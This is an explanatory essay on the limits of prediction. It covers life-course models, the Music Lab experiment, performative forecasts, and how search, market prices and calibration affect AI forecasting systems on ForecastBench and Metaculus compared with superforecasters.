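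When one of two randomly chosen people of similar age and the same sex is about to receive a certain diagnosis, Delphi-2M gives that person the higher risk 76% of the time, averaged over the diseases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy falls to 70% when the diagnosis is ten years away. The figure for death is 97%, but that result is for the next event in a person's record, and such events often follow an acute illness by only weeks or months. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did.

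Shmatko and colleagues also had the model simulate the future of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for a method that used only age and sex. After twenty years the figure was below 14%, so most of the advantage had gone. The simulations still reproduced the group's overall disease rates well. Delphi-2M can therefore correctly estimate that a certain kind of patient has a 3% chance of a stroke, but give little indication of which three in a hundred will have one. The rate is enough for a health service planning hospital beds, but a patient would also want to know whether they will be one of the three.

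A newer model, *LifeSentence* (2026), uses long-running surveys instead of registers. Given someone's history up to a random point, it correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, about three times as often as the closest earlier neural network. When it named the right event, the predicted age was off by 1.15 years on average. This is real progress in method, but the events include finishing school, which most people do at a similar age. All the models in the comparison did worst between the ages of 20 and 30, when many people's lives change most.

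A different kind of record may improve predictions more than a longer one. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applies language models to essays that Britons born in 1958 wrote as children, and reports predictions close to or better than those based on genes or expert assessment. Cognitive ability is more stable, and so easier to predict, than most of the outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge. But an essay also shows something of how a child thinks, which a questionnaire with fixed answers can easily miss.

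### The same songs in eight worlds

A person lives only once, so nobody can check whether Bella's life would have gone the same way again. Researchers can come close to doing this with songs. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

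The songs' popularity then differed between worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among listeners who saw no download counts, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. When the experimenters made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

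An imaginary urn containing one red ball and one white ball shows how this can happen. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles at a stable value, but before the first draw every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The early draws largely determine this value. If eight of the first ten balls drawn are red, the final share will probably be within about 12 percentage points of 75%.

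The experiment implies that a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the songs and of listeners' average taste could not have predicted which middling song would win. Someone who knew each visitor's taste and the order in which they would arrive could have done better, but no record contains that information. A forecaster who waited for the first few hundred downloads could also have done much better, but record companies and publishers have to decide what to back before anyone has bought it.

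Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for the same limit outside the laboratory in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, by trying to predict how widely messages would spread on Twitter. Even with a lot of information about the message, its author and the author's past success, their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated messages spreading through an artificial network, where they could control exactly how much the forecaster knew. High accuracy was possible in principle, but even slight uncertainty about each message's appeal lowered the limit considerably. They concluded that realistic limits were not far from the accuracy they had already reached, and probably lower in areas with poorer data.

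Their argument depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter. Their models also predate language models that can judge whether a joke is funny, so today's systems might estimate a message's appeal with less uncertainty. But Music Lab suggests that even perfect judgement of appeal would leave much of the spread unexplained.

### Where people will be in an hour

Some human behaviour is easier to predict. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and two colleagues studied three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people, which showed the nearest phone mast whenever someone used their phone. They calculated that someone who knew all of a person's earlier movements would still have about 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the person's location in a given hour, as if the person were choosing at random between fewer than two places. From this they worked out that the best possible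 method would name the right mast about 93% of the time. The figure was nearly the same for people who stayed close to home and people who travelled long distances.

The 93% is an upper limit, and no method had reached it. Guessing the place where a person usually was at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. Many hours are easy to predict because most people sleep in the same bed and work in the same building. Even a method that reached 93% would be wrong for more than an hour and a half a day, probably including most of the hours that a detective or a worried parent would ask about.

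Mobility is a good example of the exceptions that Lundberg and colleagues describe. The forecast covers the next hour, and a person's past locations are an excellent guide to where they will go next. With enough phone records, a machine could predict where millions of people will be this afternoon, yet be little better than a life table at predicting which of them will be alive in ten years.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

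The people in these studies did not know what the researchers had predicted for them. People who hear a forecast may act on it, but a public forecast can take their reaction into account and still come true. Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing mainly about prices, proved this in 1954. Some economists once thought that people's reactions made accurate public forecasts impossible. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that economic forecasts can defeat themselves, because people who read them change their plans.

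Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a newspaper forecasts a comfortable win, some of the candidate's supporters stay at home. Let *p* be the published forecast and *g*(*p*) the candidate's actual share of the vote, and suppose that

*g*(*p*) = 0.70 − 0.25*p*.

If the newspaper publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. If it publishes 55%, fewer supporters stay at home and the candidate gets just over 56%. But if it publishes 56%, the candidate gets exactly 56%, because 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.56. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

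A fixed point exists however strongly people react, as long as *g* has no jumps. The result can't be lower than the forecast at *p* = 0 or higher than the forecast at *p* = 1, so somewhere from 0 to 1 the curve of results must meet the line where result and forecast are equal.

The newspaper still has to find the fixed point. With the mild reaction above, it would soon reach it by always publishing the previous result, since each error is a quarter of the one before. If voters reacted six times as strongly, so that *g*(*p*) = 1.40 − 1.5*p* over the relevant range, the fixed point would still be 56%, but the same method would take the newspaper further from it each time. A forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 50%, a forecast of 50% to one of 65%, and a forecast of 65% to one of 42.5%. The newspaper would have to know the curve, and it could learn the curve from an archive of elections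 only if earlier forecasts varied enough to show how voters respond.

A determined person can make every public forecast of his own choice wrong. Suppose a man choosing between two roads goes left if the published probability of his going left is 50% or less, and right if it is higher. His reaction curve jumps from 1 to 0 without touching the line, so it has no fixed point. Someone who knew his rule could predict him perfectly if they kept the forecast secret, but if they had to publish it first, they could never score better than 0.25, the same as a person who always says 50%. Like the screen in Wolpert's self-defeating question, he contradicts whatever is forecast, and more data about him would not help.

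A crowd of such people can still be easy to forecast. Suppose a thousand people want to avoid a crowded bar, and each goes only if the forecast attendance is below their own limit. If their limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a forecast of *p* leads a share of 1 − *p* to go, so a forecast of 50% comes true.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues named this subject performative prediction and gave it a general theory. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo showed that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can make calibrated forecasts even when the reaction curve jumps. For the man at the fork, a forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 50% or 50.01%. He would go left half of the time, almost exactly as forecast. This works only if the two figures are grouped together, because he would always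 go left after one and right after the other.

Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated forecasts by publishing forecasts and observing what happens, without knowing the curve in advance. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes about four times as many attempts. This is practical for a hospital with thousands of patients, but there are too few presidential elections for it to work there.

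Forecasts that influence events can be calibrated and still score badly. In one of Perdomo's examples, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Forecasts that hover around 50% are practically calibrated but score 0.25 (lower is better), which is about the worst any fixed forecast could do. A forecast of 0% scores 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time. The forecasts near 50% are called performatively stable, because no other forecast would do better on the resulting data. The forecast of 0% is performatively optimal, because it scores best once its own influence is counted.

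A forecaster can become more accurate by making the world more predictable, which isn't always what people want. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 20%, but a 95% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors will then withdraw their money. Both 2% and 95% are fixed points, meaning that publishing either forecast produces the probability it states. A machine that announced either figure would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.02 or 0.05, and nothing in the bank's accounts could show that one forecast was true and the other false. The sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts a milder case from finance, in which a formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders began to use it.

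A forecast can also become less accurate because people act on it, and often they want this to happen. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of heart disease, and the patient takes drugs and stays well, the forecast will look less accurate than if everybody had ignored it.

These reactions also get into the records used to train later models. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention on the people it predicts, much like a medical treatment. Suppose a school uses a model to identify a group of pupils, half of whom would drop out without help, and extra support from counsellors reduces this to 10%. A new model trained on the school's files, without data on who had received help, would predict that few such pupils drop out. If the school relied on that prediction and withdrew the help, half of such pupils would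 drop out. The new model could avoid this mistake if the files also contained the old forecasts and what the counsellors did in response.

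## What AI forecasters gain from the data they are given

Researchers can measure how much an AI forecaster gains from the data it is given. They give the same system more or less information about the same events, wait for the outcomes and compare the scores. Most of these systems combine a language model with ordinary software that runs searches, keeps notes and does arithmetic.

### How a forecasting system works

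Designs differ, but a current system usually goes through these steps:

1. The language model works out what it needs to know to answer the question, and writes search queries.
2. The software runs the queries. In a test on past events, it also discards pages written after the supposed date of the forecast.
3. A model, often a smaller and cheaper one, picks out the relevant pages and summarises them.
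4. The main model weighs the evidence, states a probability, and either searches again or stops.
5. The software repeats all this several times from the beginning and combines the estimates.
6. A formula adjusts the combined estimate to correct the model's habitual errors.

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) describes how his system forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time. In one run, the model's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after it found that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 65% after it found Trump's order and a report that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches turned up little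 of use. The model then inferred that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which take years to update, and settled on 28%. Four other runs missed this point, and the average of all five was 57%.

The average did worse than the best run here, but better than a typical one. If *K* runs give forecasts *p*ₖ with an average of *p̄*, and the outcome is *o*, then

(1/*K*) Σ(*p*ₖ − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + (1/*K*) Σ(*p*ₖ − *p̄*)².

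The last term measures how much the runs disagree, and it can't be negative. In the example, the average forecast scores 0.325 and the disagreement adds between 0.03 and 0.04, so a run picked at random would score about 0.36 on average.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten times on each question. On about 500 test forecasts, averaging the ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.118 for a single run to 0.114. Asking another model to read all ten and choose a forecast worked less well than averaging, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Having that model identify where the runs differed and search for the answer did help.

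The final adjustment corrects for caution. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. Their formula pushes each forecast *p* away from 50% to a new value *p*′:

log[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = √3 × log[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The formula turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. This lowered the score from 0.114 to 0.108. Because the formula contains no information about any event, it improves only the calibration part of the meteorologist Murphy's decomposition. The improvement also suggests that these systems are underconfident, unlike Oskamp's psychologists, who became far too confident as the file grew.

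### ForecastBench

Many of these tests use questions from ForecastBench, a public competition run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every question concerns an event that has not happened yet, so no model can have read the answer (Karger, Bastani et al., 2025, *ForecastBench*). The institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks and gives AI developers 24 hours to submit forecasts, which is too little time for people to answer by hand.

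The early sets had 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. By August 2026 a set had 500, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Half of these come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a prediction market people bet on real events, and the prices can be read as probabilities, as in Garrabrant's imagined market. (Metaculus has no trading, so its crowd forecast serves as the price.) A program writes the other 250 questions from datasets, using templates. For these, forecasters predict, for instance, whether a share price, a temperature in France or the number of protests in a country will be higher on a later date. They answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and each market question once.

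The institute converts Brier scores into an index on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Entrants join at different times, so they face different questions, some much easier than others. For market questions, the institute therefore subtracts the market price's squared error from each forecast's. It averages the differences, adds back the price's average squared error over all questions, and converts the result into the index. The market score shows whether an entrant's forecasts are more accurate than the market price.

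### What a market price is worth

Each market question comes with the market price from the day the institute compiled the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. The institute runs its own models, which have no search tools, twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 of these forecast pairs from 30 runs. The price raised the score in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 index points. The typical score rose from 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 68.1.

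A program that just repeated the price would have scored 70.9. By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner could not expect to do worse than a price it has seen. The models' forecasts departed from the price, on average in the wrong direction or by too much.

Dominus then examined every entrant with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since hundreds of tests will produce a few impressive results by luck. Excluding the entries that were clearly worse than the price left 90. Chance alone would make about two of those look better than the price, and two did: an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Dominus is a pseudonym,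 but the data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Dominus is slightly unfair in describing the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, because the official scores compare entrants with the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, or 75%, scored no higher than they would have by copying the older price. There was also little room to improve on the market for about half the questions, which had prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

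An AI can forecast less accurately than a market and still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from an active prediction market, with five forecast dates for each. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was 0.126. An average weighted about two thirds to the market and one third to the system scored 0.106, better than either. The system must therefore have had useful information, or a way of interpreting it, that the traders had not fully taken into account.

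In the April 2026 version of his paper, Murphy reported that his system was the only one in his comparison that significantly beat the market price on market questions. In a revised version, which uses ForecastBench's index instead of a simpler one, the system's lead over the price is 2.3 points on 200 questions, which could be due to chance.

### When search helps

Early experiments suggested that AI forecasters gained nothing from reading the news. In the first ForecastBench round, in July 2024, the best model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.122 with the market price and 0.127 with the price and retrieved articles. Karger and colleagues concluded that recent news had not improved performance. The retrieval method was simple. A model wrote a few queries, and a program filtered and summarised the results.

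Alur and colleagues found that how the model searches makes a large difference. They tried two commercial search services on the same ForecastBench questions. With each service, the model either wrote three queries in advance or could read the results and decide what to look for next.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| Service B, three fixed queries | 0.122 |
| Service B, model chooses each query | 0.118 |
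| Service A, three fixed queries | 0.117 |
| Service A, model chooses each query | 0.114 |

The worst search method did about as well as not searching, which may explain the earlier results. Alur and colleagues suspect that Service A did better because it answered questions directly, while Service B returned web pages with little relevant text.

The best method lowered the score by only about 7%, but most of the forecasts in this test were about datasets, where news often doesn't help. On the 76 market questions, search lowered the score by 27%. Alur and colleagues tested every combination of search and market price on these questions, and blocked access to prediction markets when the price was supposed to be hidden.

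| Information | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with neither | 0.116 |
| Model with the price | 0.103 |
| The price itself, without a model | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

Search and the market price overlapped very little as sources of information. Search lowered the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. These figures hardly support the paper's conclusion that access to the price makes search much less important because traders have already read the news. Giving the price to a model without search did make up about 42% of the difference, which is useful when searching is expensive. But 76 questions is a small sample, and on the harder questions from the active market the system did worse than the price.

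The largest effect came from a live test in August 2025. Alur and colleagues had their system forecast open markets every night for a week, without seeing the prices, and scored the 64 that had closed by 26 August. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search, close to the market's 0.111, and 0.361 without search, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

A forecaster can do that badly only by being confident and wrong, and the model was probably relying on old knowledge. OpenAI's o3, the best single model that Alur and colleagues tested, was trained on text up to the end of May 2024. A model like it would have been under two months out of date for the ForecastBench questions and more than fourteen months out of date for the live ones. Markets that close within days also tend to depend on very recent events. The result therefore shows how much search helps a model with outdated knowledge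 on fast-moving questions, but 64 markets are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Other tests also favour search. *Automated Oracle*, a review of the field by accelxr, reports that one of the first such systems had a Brier score 0.020 higher without retrieval, and that in another study retrieval raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across several families of models. *TimeSeek*, by Shastri, Mostafa and Lee, tested ten models on 150 markets at five points in each market's life. Search improved the overall results of all ten models. However, it made forecasts worse in 12% of the combinations of model and time point, so real forecasters, unlike Good's ideal reasoner, can evidently lose accuracy by reading more.

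*TimeSeek* also shows that how well models do against the market depends on timing. A day after a market opened, one Claude model's error was about a sixth lower than the market's. A day before the market closed, every model's error was at least 70% higher than the market's. Shastri and colleagues attribute the early result to scarce information and few traders, and the later one to traders having absorbed a lot of news that the models miss or misread.

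### News for events, records for numbers

Different questions need different information. In the April version of his paper, Murphy removed parts of his system one at a time and measured how each removal affected its forecasts on 400 ForecastBench questions, with the market price hidden. The index he used then was 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between forecast and outcome.

| Version of the system | Market questions | Dataset questions |
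|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.0 | 69.4 |
| Without web search | 81.3 | 68.2 |
| Without data tools | 87.8 | 66.4 |
| Without running notes | 78.8 | 63.8 |

The data tools fetch past share prices, economic statistics and similar series. They helped only with dataset questions, while search helped mainly with market questions. On average, search added 3.4 points and the data tools added 2.6. Seeing the market price added 1.7.

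The running notes added more than either, at 5.1 points. After each search, the complete system writes down its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions that remain open. The version without notes had the same search engine and tools but had to keep track of a growing amount of text. The difference in accuracy therefore came from how the model handled information, as it did when Alur and colleagues let their model choose its own queries.

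For some questions, a statistical program forecasts better than a language model given the same data. ForecastBench includes questions on whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on some future date than on the day of the forecast. Murphy answered them with a program that used about 14 years of the station's records to count how often the temperature at the same time of year as the future date had been higher than on the day of the forecast. The program scored 59.1 on ForecastBench's index, against 51.0 for Cassi. Murphy's language model had the same records and did worse, so he took it out of the process. On share prices, every system he compared scored about 50, however many past prices it could fetch.

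### Data that other people lack

Market prices soon reflect public information, so firms that want to beat a market pay for information that others don't have, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. Zsolt Katona and three colleagues studied such images for 44 large American retailers in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*. An investor who bought a retailer's shares when its car parks were unusually full, and bet against them when the car parks were unusually empty, could have earned 4% to 5% more than a standard benchmark in the three days around quarterly reports.

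That study looked at investors rather than AI forecasters, but it shows how much the right private data can reveal about one number. Investors lose their advantage once enough of them have the images, because the price will then reflect what the images show. The images are still useful to someone who only wants an accurate forecast, however many other people have them.

Bridgewater gave its forecaster both commercial search and a private collection of news. The published comparison of search methods doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how much the private collection added.

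### When the answer leaks into the test

Waiting for real events is slow, so most researchers test their systems on past events and try to hide all later information. This test, called a backtest, makes a system look more accurate than it is whenever later information reaches it.

Alur and colleagues describe a question about whether the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would reach $190 by December 2024. The system is supposed to use no information from after July. A search for "Google stock price analysis" returns a page first published in June but updated in December, after the price had passed $190. A filter that checks only the publication date lets the page through. A model can also have learned the outcome in training, if its developers gave it newer text than they said.

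Murphy uses four defences to keep out information from after the forecast date. The search engine filters by date, a second model checks the results for later information, the data tools return nothing from after the forecast date, and the software blocks pages likely to contain the answer. Another model then checked what had got through, and flagged 21 of 1,377 search results, or 1.5%. A single page can be enough to reveal the answer, so the share of questions affected matters more. The flagged results were spread over 14 of the 76 questions for which the system had searched the web, or 18%.

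Murphy also measured how much foreknowledge helps by letting a version of his system see both the market price and future data. That version gained 7.9 points on his simple index, more than twice the gain from search. Even a modest leak of future data could therefore make a useless search tool look helpful.

Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. In their worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% for every question that had at least five results flagged by a model as leaks, and the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But people who checked 502 sampled search records found 25 leaks, nine of which the model had missed. The worst case doesn't account for missed leaks like these, so leakage could have affected the score more than it suggests. The live test is better evidence of the system's accuracy, because nobody knew the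 outcomes yet.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an offline archive, with about 10,100 web pages for each of 1,417 questions asked in October 2025. Systems can search only this archive, so they can't see later changes to the pages. But the archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so each new generation of models needs new questions.

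### Breadth without search

Some researchers have tested what a model can predict from its general knowledge alone. In BrainBench, a 2024 test by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a recent study's summary, identical except that one had its results changed to a plausible but false finding. The models chose the version whose text they assigned a higher probability. They were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing.

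The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences containing the results, which shows that they had been using the background and methods in each summary. Luo and colleagues also trained one model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, but this raised its accuracy by only about three percentage points, because its earlier, broader training had already given it most of what it could use. The test is easier than real forecasting, though, because the models only had to choose between a true result and a false one, and the wording of the false one may have hinted that someone had made it up.

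Broad knowledge helped less in a later test on AI research, where a model did better after training on a long record of which ideas had worked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked models to predict which of two methods would do better in experiments published after the models were trained. Standard models, including o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could read related papers. A system that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time.

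In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde tested how well language models could predict which of 30 American technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ventures had launched after the models' training ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. Each model ranked the ventures by comparing them in pairs. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised, compared with between 0.04 and 0.45 for experienced managers and investors.

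Leakage can't explain this result, but luck may explain part of it. With 30 ventures, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the best score among several models is usually partly luck. Because the task was to rank ventures, the result also doesn't show that the model could have given accurate probabilities of success.

### Which information helped most

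The next table shows the main experiments on one scale. The scores in the second row are approximate conversions from ForecastBench's index. The last row is there for comparison, since it adds no information about the events.

| What the system gained | Test | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 64 live markets, 2025 | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| Market price | ForecastBench's own models, no search tools | 0.235 | 0.102 |
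| Search | 76 market questions, 2024 | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price | The same 76, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Search | All ForecastBench questions, 2024 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Adjustment formula | All ForecastBench questions, 2024 | 0.114 | 0.108 |

Current information helped the most, and it helped more when a system knew less about recent events. A market price can replace much of the news for a model without search, but it adds less for a system that has already read the news. Past records helped with questions about numbers that follow a pattern, such as a seasonal one, but not with questions about share prices. On the full set of ForecastBench questions, a one-line formula gained about 70% as much as the best search method.

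None of these experiments showed a large benefit from giving a model more old text to read. The closest test was the extra neuroscience reading, which improved results by three percentage points. A model that had read everything published up to last year, but nothing since, might still do worse than a coin toss on markets that close next week.

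## AI forecasters, the best humans and the room left above them

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters. The highest-ranked came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

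AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May on dataset questions, where it helps to be able to look up long series of numbers. On 29 June, according to Dominus, Cassi's system became the first AI to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often call for a judgement about a one-off event.

For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The test's p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the hypothesis is true. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the institute could not reject it for any of these systems. But failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true, especially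 when there is little data.

The comparison includes little human data. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters made a single set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have an outcome so far. The AI systems answered different questions in later rounds, so the scoring compares each side with the market price on its own questions. The superforecasters' average squared error was 0.017 lower than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 lower, a gap of 0.005. Judging by the margins of error that Dominus gives for these two figures, the gap would have to reach about 0.024 to stand out from chance, which is more than the superforecasters' whole lead over the market.

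The institute acknowledged most of these weaknesses. It warned that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time, that rankings may change as more questions close, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but had apparently not published it by early December.

### Good Judgment's reply

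Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with human scores frozen in 2024. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. People's skill has probably not changed much in two years, so the age of the scores matters mainly because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison depends on the statistical method used to link the two sets of scores.

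Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. They normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news arrives, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had made nearly the opposite complaint about an earlier comparison, which set one model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are fair, since the median of 39 people who have not talked to each other should beat a typical superforecaster but might lose to a good team. Cassi's system has a similar advantage because it combines forecasts from several models.

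Another objection is that AI forecasters may just copy market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given on ForecastBench, and Good Judgment asks whether the leading systems do the same. Dominus's figures make this unlikely for Cassi's system, which scored 76.6 on ForecastBench's index. Repeating the market price would have scored between 70.9 and 72.3, depending on the date of the price. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, had also seen a market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

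Good Judgment's best evidence that people still have an advantage comes from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% has a squared error of only 0.0064 when the event happens, so the superforecasters' greater confidence improved their score very little. The Federal Reserve also makes only about eight rate decisions a year, which is too few to show who predicts them better.

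### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer some of the same questions as AI forecasting programs (bots) in the same season. The Pros' forecasts stay hidden, so the bots cannot copy them. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of ten bots. It chooses these bots by their results on other questions, to avoid picking ones that were merely lucky on the shared questions.

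For yes-or-no questions, the score is based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome. It is the bots' logarithm minus the Pros', averaged and multiplied by 100, so a negative score means the Pros did better. At −20, if the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, the Pros would typically have given it 61%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
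| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Pros' lead had a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better than the bots. But that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the season does not show that the two teams were equal either. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much too large to dismiss as chance. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's Pros led the bots "by a large margin" every time, but the two 2026 seasons have made that argument out of date.

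In the summer, four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did best on questions that asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver, and worst on multiple-choice questions. That comparison included only 21 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so this pattern could easily be chance.

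### The Metaculus Cup

The result that attracted the most attention came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who describes himself as a polymath, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

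*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in July Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup. Events with a 15% chance do happen, and a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck can affect who wins. If fifty entrants were equally skilled and their scores differed only by luck, the winner would still typically score more than two standard deviations above the average, but would be no more likely than the others to win the next Cup.

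In Alexander's figures, four of the top ten in the spring Cup, two people and two bots, were also in the top ten partway through the summer. If the places had been drawn at random among some fifty regular entrants, about two would have repeated. Another bot from the spring's top ten had dropped to 40th. This rough comparison suggests that skill counts, but that much of the ranking changes from one season to the next.

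The scoring also rewards forecasters who answer many questions and keep their answers up to date, which is very easy for a machine. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. But it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs at the time, so its win probably wasn't all luck. But the human entrants may not have been the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The Pros' contest is better evidence, and it suggests a tie.

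### Where AI forecasters are weaker or untested

Nearly all of these questions are about whether something will happen within a few months. People making decisions often want to know something else, such as what will happen if they choose one policy over another.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. A later Astral Codex Ten post, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, says AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because if the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

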